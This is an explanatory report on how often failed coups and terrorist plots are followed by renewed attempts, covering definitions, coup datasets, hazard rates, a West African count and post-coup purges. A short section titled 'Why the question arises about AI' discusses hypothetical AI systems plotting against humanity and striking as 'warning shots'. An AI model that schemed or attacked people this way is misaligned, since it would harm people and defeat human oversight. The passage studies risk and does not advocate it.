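# Base rates of renewed attempts after failed coups and terrorist plots

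## What a repeat rate measures

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome across a class of similar cases, and forecasters start from it before looking at the details of a particular case. After a failed coup or terrorist plot, the outcome of interest is another attempt. A president whose guards have beaten off a mutinous battalion has to decide how long to keep tanks around the palace, and police who have arrested a bomb-maker have to decide whom to keep watching. It would help both to know the repeat rate, which is the share of failed attempts after which a specified kind of actor tries again within a specified time. The same history can yield a low or a very high repeat rate, depending on what counts as an attempt and as a failure, whose later attempts are included, and how many years the count covers.

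### Attempts, plots and failures

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt when members of the armed forces, or of some other elite inside the state, make an illegal and overt move to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt need not cause any deaths. Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, but that was not a coup because a foreign army is not part of the Ugandan state. When some Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food, that was a mutiny, because they never challenged the prime minister. Rules like these affect any count of repeats. An officer whose coup fails, and who escapes abroad and returns with a rebel army, has made one coup attempt under this definition, even though he has tried twice to remove the president.

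An attempt is "overt", meaning a visible move to carry out the act, whereas a plot is still only planning. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot. Powell and Thyne leave the case out because nobody had moved against the government and it is unclear whether the officers ever would have. They exclude plots in general because the large news organisations miss many of them and because governments have a motive to invent or exaggerate them as a pretext for repression.

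Terrorism researchers draw the line in much the same place. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles the Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide list of attacks by non-state actors. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) counts an attack only if the attackers were "out the door" and on their way. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not count. An arsonist whom the police stop just before he lights the fire has therefore made an attempt. If they arrest him a week earlier, while he is still buying petrol, his case is a foiled plot, meaning one that the authorities stop before the plotters can carry it out.

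Studies define "foiled" differently. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) uses "foiled" for plots stopped by anybody's intervention, including a relative's or a passer-by's, and "failed" for plots that came to nothing because of the plotters themselves, such as through a mechanical mistake or a change of intention. A plot can be both. Petter Nesser's *Foiled plots* (University of Oslo, 2019) also counts plots as "foiled" when they ended because of the plotters' own mistakes or changes of heart. Two studies' counts of foiled plots may therefore cover different kinds of events.

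Leaving out plots altogether can hide failed first attempts. *Plots, Attacks, and the Measurement of Terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2025) discusses plot attrition, the tendency of plots to derail before they become attacks. Nesser gives the example of the 2006 plan to bring down several airliners flying from Britain across the Atlantic, which does not appear in the Global Terrorism Database. If the police break up a group's first plan and its second succeeds, a list of attacks alone will include only the success, so the group will not count as having tried again after a failure. Including plots creates the opposite problem, because some were only talk, and counting those as failures lowers the repeat rate.

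Failure also needs a definition. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev kept him out of power for only three days, so it counts as a failure. They concede that the one-week cutoff is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered counting a coup as successful if it installed a government of the conspirators' choosing, but rejected that test because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. For example, the officers who overthrew the Mauritanian regime in 2005 barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed, and it is hard to say whose choice the resulting government was. The seven-day rule is easy to check against newspaper reports, but it gives odd results near the cutoff. If a junta falls on the eighth day, its coup counts as a success, so a new coup a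 month later is not a repeat after failure.

The test for terrorist attacks is much more lenient. START judges success by an attack's tangible effects, not by the attackers' larger goals. A bomb that goes off is a success even if the building stands, and a hijacking is a success if the hijackers control the aircraft at any point. An assassination fails unless the intended victim dies, even if the attack kills bystanders. A group could therefore carry out a hundred successful attacks without achieving any of its goals, so a claim that terrorists "succeeded" after an earlier failure means little unless it specifies which kind of success.

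A repeat rate also depends on where one attempt ends and the next begins. START counts four truck bombs that explode almost together in different parts of a city as four incidents. If one failed to detonate and the others exploded a minute later, treating each incident as a separate attempt would produce one failure and three renewed attempts. Anyone computing a repeat rate from such a list has to merge coordinated attacks first.

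### Who makes the next attempt

"Another attempt" can mean four things. The same person may try again, or the same group may, with or without that person. Anyone may make a new attempt in the same country or against the same target. Someone elsewhere may imitate the first attempt. Each meaning has its own rate, and different officials need different rates. A parole board needs the rate for the person, and an intelligence service needs the rate for the organisation. A president needs the rate for the country, because plotters with no connection to the earlier ones could also overthrow him.

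The repeat rate for a country can never be lower than the rate for the same plotter in the same country, because an officer who tries again where he failed also adds an attempt in that country. The rate of imitation abroad has no such relation to the others. It is also the hardest of the four to establish, because a second attack soon after a first doesn't prove that the second attacker knew of the first, let alone copied it. Groups split, merge and change their names, so whoever keeps the list must decide whether a splinter faction is the same group.

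The unit of counting matters as much as the actor. If thirty officers join a coup that fails, and one of them later joins another coup, the repeat rate is about 3 per cent when counted by person but 100 per cent when counted by coup, because the one failed coup had a participant who tried again. Both figures are correct, but either is misleading without its unit.

A repeat rate does not by itself show that a failed attempt caused the next one. In a country with a coup attempt every two years, most failed attempts will be followed by another within a few years, even if failure does not make another attempt more likely. Finding out whether failure raises or lowers the danger requires comparing the repeat rate with the rate of attempts in otherwise similar places or periods without a recent failure.

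### Three rates

The definitions are easier to keep apart in symbols. Write P(X | Y) for the probability of X given that Y has happened, and let F stand for a failed attempt. Let T be the wait from that failure until the next attempt by the stated kind of actor, and let S be the wait until that kind of actor's next successful attempt. For a window of t years, the repeat rate is

R(t) = P(T ≤ t | F).

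The eventual-success rate is the share of failed attempts after which a successful one comes within the window:

E(t) = P(S ≤ t | F).

The eventual-success rate, E(t), can never exceed the repeat rate, R(t), because an actor has to try again to succeed. If 40 per cent of failures lead to exactly one further try, and a quarter of those tries succeed, E(t) is 10 per cent. It is higher if some actors try three or four times.

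The look-back rate starts from the other end. It is the share of successful attempts that had a failed one before them:

L(t) = P(a failure in the previous t years | success).

The share of failed groups that later succeed (the eventual-success rate) can be very different from the share of successful groups that had failed before (the look-back rate). Suppose 200 groups fail at their first attempt and six of them later succeed, while two other groups succeed at once. The eventual-success rate is 6 out of 200, or 3 per cent, but the look-back rate is 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. Someone who studies the eight successes will find that most of them had failed before, and may conclude that failed groups usually succeed eventually, when 97 per cent of them did not. Famous cases encourage this mistake because people remember the failures that were followed by success.

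### The window, the hazard and the end of the record

A repeat rate has no definite meaning without a time window, because almost any rate rises as the window lengthens. If an actor who has not yet tried again has a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, his repeat rate is 10 per cent over one year, 41 per cent over five and 65 per cent over ten.

That yearly 10 per cent is the hazard: the chance that the event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If h(1) is the hazard in the first year after the failure, h(2) in the second, and so on, then

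R(t) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Each bracket is the chance of getting through one more year without an attempt. The hazard shows how the risk is spread over the years, which the repeat rate does not. An actor whose hazard is 30 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 2 per cent in each of the next three has the same five-year repeat rate as the actor above, 41 per cent. But after two quiet years, the first actor still has a 27 per cent chance of trying again before the five years are up, while the second has about 6 per cent. The president with the tanks around his palace would have reason to keep them there in the first case and send them home in the second.

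An invented country shows how these quantities come out of a record. Its list of attempts covers ten years and contains five events.

| Year | Event | Wait until the same group's next attempt | Wait until anyone's next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A tries and fails | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | Group B tries and fails | 4 years | 1 year |
| 3 | Group A, under a new leader, tries and fails | none in 7 years | 3 years |
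| 6 | Group B tries and succeeds | | |
| 7 | Group C tries and fails | none in 3 years | none in 3 years |
| 10 | The record stops | | |

The same group tried again within five years after two of the four failures (A's first and B's), but not after A's second. Somebody in the country tried again after three of the four. A's first leader never reappears, so his same-person rate is zero even though his group tried again.

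Group C failed in year 7, and the record stops three years later, before a five-year window could close, so its case is censored. If the analyst counts C as a group that gave up, the same-group repeat rate is 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent, which is too low if C strikes in year 11. Leaving C out gives 2 out of 3, or 67 per cent, but ignores its three observed years without an attempt. The usual remedy is to calculate the hazard, counting each case for as long as it was observed. Two years after failure, all four cases were still under observation and one ended in a new attempt, a hazard of 1/4. By four years after failure, C had dropped out of view and A's first case had already ended, leaving two cases. One of those ended in a new attempt, a hazard of 1/2. The chance of going five years without a repeat is then 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the repeat rate is 5/8, or about 63 per cent. With so few cases,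 this figure is useless as a forecast. The method also assumes that cases that dropped out of view would have repeated at the same rate as those still observed, which is doubtful when the most recent plotters face a different police force or regime.

The country's only success, B's in year 6, came within five years of all three earlier failures, so the country's eventual-success rate counts all three as followed by a success. The look-back rate is 100 per cent because that one success had failures before it.

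A case is censored when the record stops while the plotter could still try again, which differs from a case that has ended. Kaplan's *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012) measures a plot from its start until the plotters carry it out or the authorities step in, whichever comes first. The wait after a failure can also end in more than one way, because the plotter may try again or die, or his group may dissolve. A plotter who dies without trying again belongs in the denominator as someone who did not repeat, and an analyst who treats him as censored will overstate the repeat rate. Prison is an intermediate case. It can keep a man's chance of another attempt near zero for ten years until his release, so a five-year window that opens on the day of his arrest measures mostly the length of his sentence.

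### Why the question arises about AI

These rates also matter to people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. An AI warning shot is a harmful or unauthorised act by an AI system that falls short of catastrophe and shows that worse is possible. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that if many AI systems were plotting against humanity, the most overconfident would strike first, fail, and alert people, but adds that one attack might set off others because the remaining systems would expect a crackdown. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) is more pessimistic. It finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring about an adequate response, and advises against waiting for one. Both positions depend partly on whether the next attempt after a failure comes from the same system or a different one, how soon it comes, and how likely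 it is to succeed. Coups and terrorism have the long record of failed attempts that AI lacks, though the plotters in that record are human.

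## How often another coup attempt follows in the same country

Of 46 failed coups in West Africa up to 1999, 25 (54 per cent) were followed by another attempt in the same country within five years, and 14 (30 per cent) by a successful coup in that time. These figures come from a count of one list of coups, explained below, and cover only fifteen countries. They do not establish whether a failed coup makes another attempt more likely. The best-known studies of repeated coups examine either successful coups or all attempts together, not failures alone.

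### The lists of coups

Calculating how often coup attempts recur in a country requires only a dated list of attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. Several research teams publish such lists, but the lists differ. Powell and Thyne made theirs by merging 14 earlier datasets and checking the events against newspapers and other records. They kept 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, and rejected about 810 others. For 171 of the rejected events, they found no evidence that anyone had acted against the government. In another 167, mostly plots and rumours, nobody had openly tried to take power.

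*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall 2016), from the Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation, includes plots but lists them separately. Its four categories are successful coups, failed attempts, plots that a government discovered, and plots that a government merely alleged. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete and think their coverage of failed attempts is good, but they have more doubts about both kinds of plot. Like Powell and Thyne, they warn that officials use allegations of plots to justify repression. They count a coup as successful only if the new leader holds power for at least a month. If a junta falls after two weeks, they therefore count its coup as a failure, whereas Powell and Thyne, who require only seven days, count it as a success.

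The largest list is the *Coup d'État Project* from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois. It has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. An earlier version, which ran to 2023, had 1,000. Most of the growth since then comes from rechecking other researchers' lists. According to the Cline Center's version notes, its researchers added 66 events from the candidates that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus, a dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright published in 2021. They require at least two sources for each event. They have also reclassified some events, such as a Brazilian "attempt" of December 2022 that is now listed as a conspiracy.

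*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its list of military coups with several others. The first three rows below use totals from that paper, and the last uses the Cline Center's current totals.

| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Share successful | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% | left out |
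| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% | left out |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% | kept in separate categories |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% | 281 more, in a separate category |

The first two totals are almost equal, but the underlying lists differ. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. They excluded events whose plotters they could not identify, events that were only soldiers' mutinies against their officers, and events led by civilians. They also raised the threshold for success to ten days. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that a coming update would substantially revise their data.

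Differences like these affect repeat rates more than totals. Newspapers report the overthrow of a president anywhere, but they may miss a failed mutiny in a small capital. If a failed coup is missing from the list, the count is one failure short, and if that coup was a second attempt, the earlier failure wrongly appears to have had no follow-up. Powell and Thyne checked for this kind of bias and found that the events they could not verify were most common in the regions Western reporters cover least, though the differences between regions were small enough to be chance.

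### The coup trap

Coups are concentrated in certain countries. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses Powell and Thyne's data, reports 23 coups in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984 and 17 in Sudan between 1955 and 2023, while South Africa has had none since 1950. Political scientists have found that a coup raises the chance of further coups in the same country, which they call the "coup trap."

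The classic study, *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), covers 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, but this could be because poverty leads to coups or because coups ruin economies, so Londregan and Poole estimated both effects together. They found that governments in poor countries were much more likely to fall to a coup. A coup also raised the chance of further coups, even after they accounted for income. They found little sign that coups slowed growth.

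Later work disputes the point about growth. *Coups Cut GDP 10–12% Within Five Years*, a summary of a study of successful coups, reports that income per head is 10 to 12 per cent lower five years after the coup and that the loss has not begun to shrink. If so, part of the coup trap may be economic, because a successful coup makes the country poorer and poverty makes another coup more likely.

Londregan and Poole's finding is about governments that fell. Powell and Thyne point out that the data come from an older handbook whose definition of an "irregular" transfer of power includes takeovers by groups outside the government, so some of the "coups" may have been rebel victories. These limits don't make the result wrong, but they make it a poor guide to what happens after loyal troops have put down a mutiny and the president is still in office.

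### An after-effect, or lasting conditions?

A country might have repeated coups because each one makes the next more likely, which statisticians call state dependence. Lasting conditions, such as poverty or a divided army, might also produce coups at a steady rate regardless of recent coups. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio 2025) combines both explanations, with weak economies and uncompetitive elections keeping the risk high and each coup raising it further. The two explanations are hard to separate because both can produce the same record of coups.

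Suppose that country A has a coup attempt in 30 per cent of years and country B in 2 per cent, and that nothing that happens in one year affects the next. If an analyst pools the two countries, there will be an attempt in 28 per cent of the years right after an attempt, but in only 14 per cent of the years right after a quiet one. An attempt will appear to double the risk because nearly all the years after an attempt are A's, while the years after a quiet one come from both countries.

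Now suppose two identical countries, in each of which an attempt raises the next year's risk from 14 to 28 per cent. The pooled data will again show these two rates, and attempts will again happen in about 16 per cent of all years. But the two situations call for different policies, because preventing this year's attempt would halve next year's risk in this second pair of countries and leave it unchanged in the first.

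One way to tell them apart is to compare countries that are alike in other respects. This only works if the researcher knows which respects matter, and there are many candidates. Belkin and Schofer (2003) separated slow-moving structural causes of coups from immediate triggers such as a recession, according to a survey of the field by Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*. Gassebner and colleagues collected 66 proposed causes of coups from 42 earlier studies and tested which ones predicted coups regardless of what else was in the model.

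One study covered 164 countries month by month from 1952 to 2011 and included 465 coup attempts. About 14 per cent of these attempts came in a year in which the same country had already had one. The researchers included seven common factors in every model. One was whether the country had had any coup attempt since 1950 or independence, and three more described the time since the last one. They then added the other 59 factors in every combination of up to three, estimating more than three million models in all. A factor passed their test if more than 90 per cent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

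One of the two versions of the analysis allowed each region of the world its own average level of risk. In that version, a previous coup attempt easily passed the test, with a score of 99.7 per cent, and on average it added 1.3 percentage points to the chance of an attempt in any given month. That is a large increase, because the average monthly chance across the countries and months in these models was at most about 1 per cent. The extra risk would add up to about 15 points if it stayed that high for a year, but in the same models it falls as time passes since the last coup.

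The other version gave each country its own average level of risk, and so compared each country only with itself at other times. Here the variable for a previous coup attempt failed the test, with a score of 68 per cent and an average effect slightly below zero. The effect was statistically significant in 73 per cent of these models, so with a score that low it must have been positive in some and negative in others. The obvious interpretation is that the coup trap disappears once lasting conditions are controlled for.

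That reading is premature. Gassebner and colleagues attribute the result to the variable hardly changing over time, since a country that has had a coup attempt counts as having had one in every later year. The comparison is also biased against finding a trap, because the years up to and including a country's first coup contain exactly one coup by definition. If a country has a constant 10 per cent risk each year and its first coup comes in the third year, the rate for those years is one in three, and the country will seem to have become safer afterwards even though its risk never changed. Countries whose first coup comes late don't balance this out, because they have few years left to observe.

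The time since the last attempt is a fairer test because it changes every month. In the typical model with a separate average for each country, it still clearly helped to predict the next attempt, though the result was much weaker in some of the models. This is some evidence that an attempt raises the risk of another and that the effect fades. It is not proof, because a country's circumstances can also worsen for a few years and then improve, which could produce the same pattern. Gassebner and colleagues claim only a correlation.

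### Successful coups and failed ones

None of this separates successful coups from failed ones. About half of the 465 attempts succeeded, and the variable for a previous coup counts both the same way, though there are reasons to expect them to have different effects.

Gassebner and colleagues describe an officer's decision with a simple formula. A coup is worth trying if

p × B + (1 − p) × C

is greater than the value of leaving things as they are, where p is the chance of success, B is what the plotters gain if they win, and C is the (negative) payoff if they lose. Say B is 10, C is −5 and leaving things alone is worth 0. Then a coup is worth trying only if p is above one third. Gassebner and colleagues argue that a recent coup makes another more likely because it shows that soldiers can overcome the difficulty of organising in secret. A success plainly shows this, and officers who had put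 their chances at 30 per cent might now put them at 40 and decide to act. A failure gives mixed information. It reveals that some officers were willing to risk their lives against the president, and also that the president could beat them. A government that survives will usually purge the army too, which lowers p again.

The natural way to measure the difference is to compare what follows successful and failed coups, since both kinds of country were unstable enough to have an attempt. Jong-A-Pin and Yu (2014) used this design to study economic growth, with failed coups as the comparison group. But failed and successful coups tend to have different leaders. Albrecht and colleagues found that attempts by senior officers who already belong to the political elite are much more likely to succeed than attempts by officers outside it, who led 286 of their 477 coups. Outsiders are therefore overrepresented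 among failed coups, and the people who might try again afterwards differ as well. Jong-A-Pin and Yu tried to correct for this kind of bias by controlling for the factors that make a coup succeed.

### A count for West Africa

Readers can examine some of these questions using Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, which lists every African coup he knows of by country and date and marks plots and allegations separately. For this list, he counted a coup as successful if its leaders held central authority for at least a week.

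Marshall records five successful coups in Benin between 1963 and 1972, followed by five failures in 1975, 1977, 1988, 1992 and 1995. Another attempt came within five years of the first, third and fourth failures, so the repeat rate is three out of five. No coup succeeded after any of the failures by 2004, so the eventual-success rate is zero. The look-back rate is also zero because no recorded failure came before any of the successes, so a study of only the successful coups would suggest that coups in Benin worked the first time.

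The table extends the count to every West African country on Marshall's list. Choosing countries by region keeps the selection independent of how their coups turned out. An attempt is an event that Marshall marks as a successful or failed coup, not as a plot or an allegation. His list runs to the end of 2004, plus a few later events that the count ignores. The first three columns also leave out failures after 1999, because the list does not cover the full five years after them.

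| Country | Failed coups to 1999 | Another attempt within 5 years | A success within 5 years | Successful coups to 2004 | With a failure in the 5 years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Burkina Faso | 0 | – | – | 5 | 0 |
| Gambia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ghana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Guinea | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ivory Coast | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
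| Liberia | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mali | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mauritania | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Niger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Senegal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Sierra Leone | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Togo | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **All fifteen** | **46** | **25** | **14** | **44** | **14** |

The five-year repeat rate is 25 out of 46, or 54 per cent. The eventual-success rate is 14 out of 46, or 30 per cent, and the look-back rate is 14 out of 44, or 32 per cent. The last two are close only by coincidence and can differ within a single country. In Ivory Coast the look-back rate is one out of one, because the only successful coup had a failure shortly before it, but the eventual-success rate is one out of three, because only one of the three failures had a success shortly after it.

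The repeat rate also varies widely between countries. Togo, Ghana, Sierra Leone and Benin account for 17 of the 25 repeats, while nobody tried again within five years of any of Guinea's three failures. Four of Togo's eight failures came between late August and early December 1991 and could reasonably count as one crisis. Merging them lowers the overall repeat rate to 22 out of 43, or 51 per cent.

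Another attempt is most likely in the first year. In 13 of the 46 cases (28 per cent), the next attempt came within a year. The shortest gap between a failed attempt and a successful one was in Ghana, where Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, failed on 15 May 1979 and took power on 4 June. Of the 33 cases with no new attempt in the first year, 12 had one in the next four years, a hazard of about 11 per cent a year. The hazard did not decline steadily after the first year, and five of those 12 attempts came in the fifth year.

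How much of this would have happened anyway? One rough test is to imagine that each country's attempts had fallen at random dates. If a country has had n attempts in T years, the chance that at least one of the others lands in the five years after a given failure is

1 − (1 − 5/T)^(n−1).

Benin had ten attempts in about 44 years of independence. If their dates were random, each failure would have a 66 per cent chance of being followed by another attempt within five years, so about 3.3 of its five failures would be, and three were. Across all fifteen countries (counting Liberia from 1946, when Marshall's list begins), random dates would give about 24 repeats after the 46 failures, and there were 25. Knowing that an attempt had just failed therefore added almost nothing to an estimate of the five-year risk based on the country's overall record.

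Repeat attempts were concentrated in the first year after a failed coup. There were 13 in that year, compared with the six or seven expected if the dates were random, and 12 in the following four years, compared with about 18 expected. The sample is small, and the first-year excess may be smaller than it looks because three of the 13 early repeats belong to Togo's 1991 crisis.

The pattern was different after successful coups. Of the 43 successes up to 1999, 32 (74 per cent) were followed by another attempt within five years, compared with about 22 expected if the dates were random. Another coup succeeded within five years in 19 cases, or 44 per cent, compared with 30 per cent after failures. This fits the idea that the coup trap mainly follows successful coups. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the comparison accounts for each country's average rate of attempts but not for changes in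 that rate over time. All of Benin's successful coups, for example, came in one decade of political turmoil, which may have caused the whole series.

Other reasonable definitions and time windows change the figures. Counting plots and allegations as renewed attempts raises the repeat rate after failure from 54 to 67 per cent. Some of those plots may have been invented, but leaving them out can exclude real ones. Marshall lists Thomas Quiwonkpa, a Liberian general, as the leader of an alleged plot in 1983 and of an actual coup attempt in 1985. A window of six years instead of five would add two repeats, one in Liberia and one in Sierra Leone, where the next attempt came five years and five weeks after the failure.

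In the later list, Marshall and Marshall reclassified four of the successful coups. They put the changes of leader in Benin in 1965, Mali in 1991 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999 under forced resignations, and Burkina Faso's in 1987 under assassinations. Without these four, the repeat rate after failure stays at 25 out of 46, the eventual-success rate falls to 13 out of 46, and the look-back rate is 13 out of 40, still about a third.

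### Since 2004

Africa has had many more coups and coup attempts since Marshall's list ended, including in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Guinea-Bissau, Gabon, Niger, Burkina Faso and Benin. Gabon had only one attempt on the list, a failure in 1964, and then no other attempt for about 55 years. On 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station but failed to start an uprising. Four years and seven months later, on 30 August 2023, the presidential guard overthrew President Ali Bongo.

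In Niger, soldiers attacked the presidential palace on 31 March 2021, days before Mohamed Bazoum was due to take office, and loyal troops drove them off. Bazoum's own guard removed him in July 2023, just over two years later. Powell and Thyne have provisionally listed a further attempt, dated 29 August 2026, but have not yet coded its outcome. It came about three years after a successful coup, which was also the more common pattern in the older West African record.

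Marshall's list has no failed coups for Burkina Faso. In September 2015 the presidential guard detained the interim president but gave up after about a week, close to the seven-day threshold between a failed and a successful coup. The next attempt came more than six years later, in January 2022, and succeeded, as did another eight months after that. The 2015 failure therefore had no repeat within five years but was followed by a successful coup within ten.

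On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, but loyal forces defeated them the same day. The previous attempt in Benin on Marshall's list was thirty years earlier.

Failed coups in Gabon, Niger and Burkina Faso were all eventually followed by successful ones, two of them within five years. That is a much worse record than the older count, but these countries are in the news because soldiers took power there, so picking them selects for failures that came before a success. The older rates may still be too low for the present. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded, compared with about half over the whole period since 1950. If attempts now succeed more often, the same repeat rate will produce more successful coups. The five years after Benin's latest failed coup run until December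 2030.

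## What a failed coup does to the plotters and the regime

Governments that survive a coup attempt usually punish the plotters, remove people who might sympathise with them, and reorganise the armed forces. Much of this happens within weeks or months, so it affects how often somebody tries again and how often they succeed. The West African repeat rate of 54 per cent is for rulers who had just been warned and had a chance to respond.

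### The first weeks

*The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, describes how Siaka Stevens, the leader of Sierra Leone, responded to a failed coup. On 23 March 1971 soldiers attacked his home, and the army commander, John Bangura, announced a coup on the radio. Stevens hid, and the coup collapsed when the army's third-in-command denounced it in a broadcast and other senior officers arrested Bangura. On 26 March Stevens signed a defence pact with neighbouring Guinea, and two days later the first of 200 to 300 Guinean troops arrived to protect him. He paid the soldiers who had stayed loyal about 40,000 leones to accept the foreign troops and their own disarmament. On 4 April he proposed a new paramilitary force, which became his personal police. Within a month of the coup he was executive president under a new constitution. The government tried Bangura for treason and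 executed him in June.

Other governments have been just as severe. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth, 2016) reports that after members of Cameroon's Republican Guard rebelled against President Paul Biya in April 1984, he disbanded the guard, and most of the rebel officers faced execution or long prison terms. In Benin in 1975, the leader of a failed coup went to prison, seven plotters received death sentences and five life sentences.

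Some plotters get another chance. Jerry Rawlings was under arrest in Ghana after his failed coup when a second coup freed him and brought him to power. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who sent tanks towards Algiers in December 1967, went into hiding when his coup failed. He organised several attempts to assassinate President Houari Boumédiène before fleeing to Tunisia the following June. A list of coups would probably include only his first attempt, because he was a fugitive and no longer part of the state when he made the later ones.

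Executions and long prison sentences push the rate at which the same plotters try again towards zero. The country's rate of renewed attempts then depends on other potential plotters and what the ruler does about them.

### Finding the disloyal

A dictator normally has trouble learning who is loyal, because officers and ministers who dislike him have good reason to hide it. A coup forces these officials to choose sides in public. Timoneda and colleagues argue that a ruler who survives one learns that the threat is real and who some of his enemies are. Members of the elite who stayed out of the coup also learn that a rival faction could have taken their positions, so they may prefer a stronger ruler to another coup. The elite restrain the ruler mainly through the threat of a coup, so he has less to fear from them for a while after some of them have tried one and failed.

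Whether the next plotters conclude that the ruler is strong depends on why the coup failed. They learn something about their chances if loyal troops defeated it, but not much if it failed by accident. *The Morning After*, a JOP Blog post in which political scientists summarise their research on cabinet purges, reports that bad weather and poor network connections have both contributed to failures.

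*The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) measured what share of the cabinet rulers replaced each year in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet, or two to three more ministers than usual in a cabinet of 25. Those most at risk were vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers, and ministers responsible for defence or diplomacy, especially if they were new to the post or did not belong to the ruler's party. Loyal veterans with minor portfolios were no more likely to be replaced than in other years. Rulers seem to be removing people who could organise the next coup, whether or not they were involved in the last one.

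Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, repeated the analysis with the original data and several other statistical methods and reached the same overall conclusion. The effect lost statistical significance in one version, which included all the original control variables plus new ones for how the ruler had divided up his armed forces. They also replaced actual coup attempts with an estimate of each country's yearly coup risk. Higher risk predicted more cabinet changes when they compared each country with itself over time, but not when they compared each leader with himself. Perhaps a leader needs an actual attempt to give him the information and the excuse for a purge, but this test cannot establish that.

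### Do purges work?

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, built a dataset of how severely leaders punished failed coups and compared it with how long those leaders then stayed in office. Harsher purges went with longer tenure among authoritarian leaders but not among democratic ones. Changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure for either group.

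The finding is limited as evidence about repeat rates. A ruler who is already secure can purge more harshly with less risk, so some of the connection may exist because security leads to purges rather than the reverse. The finding is also about tenure, not renewed attempts, and a ruler who defeats four more coups can have both a long tenure and a very high repeat rate.

In a study of civil wars, Braithwaite and Sudduth found that the effect of a military purge depends on the rank of the people removed. They recorded 416 purges in autocracies between 1969 and 2003, of which 191 reached the top of the armed forces or the ministries that control them. In countries that had already had a civil conflict, a purge at the top was associated with a 75 per cent lower risk of renewed conflict the next year. When they counted purges at every rank, they found no clear effect. They think that removing a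 general shows potential rebels that the ruler is strong. That reasoning might apply to officers considering a coup, but the study did not test it.

### Libya and the concentration of power

A purge is often part of a larger change that political scientists call personalisation, in which a ruler takes control of decisions and appointments away from colleagues who could restrain him. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 at the head of a council of twelve officers. By 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing influence. In 1975 some members of the council and several army officers attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi then cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He stopped recruiting soldiers on professional merit and began giving sensitive posts to members of his tribe, and later to his family.

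These measures didn't prevent further attempts. In August 1980 an air force unit at Tobruk rebelled, and Gaddafi needed help from East German military advisers to defeat it. He then created several overlapping paramilitary forces to balance the army. Another coup failed in October 1993. At least two attempts therefore followed the 1975 failure, but none succeeded in the 36 years before a civil war removed him in 2011.

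To find out whether this was typical, Timoneda and colleagues used a personalism score from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators. Four are about the security forces, such as whether the ruler has a guard loyal only to him and whether he promotes officers for loyalty. The other four are about the ruling party and appointments to high office. The data cover dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and include 139 failed coups.

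The score rose by 0.009 on average in years without a coup attempt and by 0.06 when a ruler survived one. A statistical model that follows the same rulers for three years before and after a failed coup predicts a rise from 0.37 to 0.50 in the first two years after it. In Libya the increase was 62 per cent. Most of the change came in the security forces, and it remained with officer purges excluded from the score. Failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars had no comparable effect, which supports the argument that a threat from inside the regime gives the ruler a special opportunity. The long-run effect, measured over the full period, was smaller and at best on the edge of statistical significance.

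They also tried to show that the failed coups caused the increase. They compared 23 rulers who had survived a coup with a synthetic control, a weighted average of rulers from a pool of 39 who had experienced a successful coup but no failed one. They chose the weights to make this average resemble the survivors before the failed coup. The two had similar scores before the failed coup, but a year later the survivors' scores were 0.06 higher.

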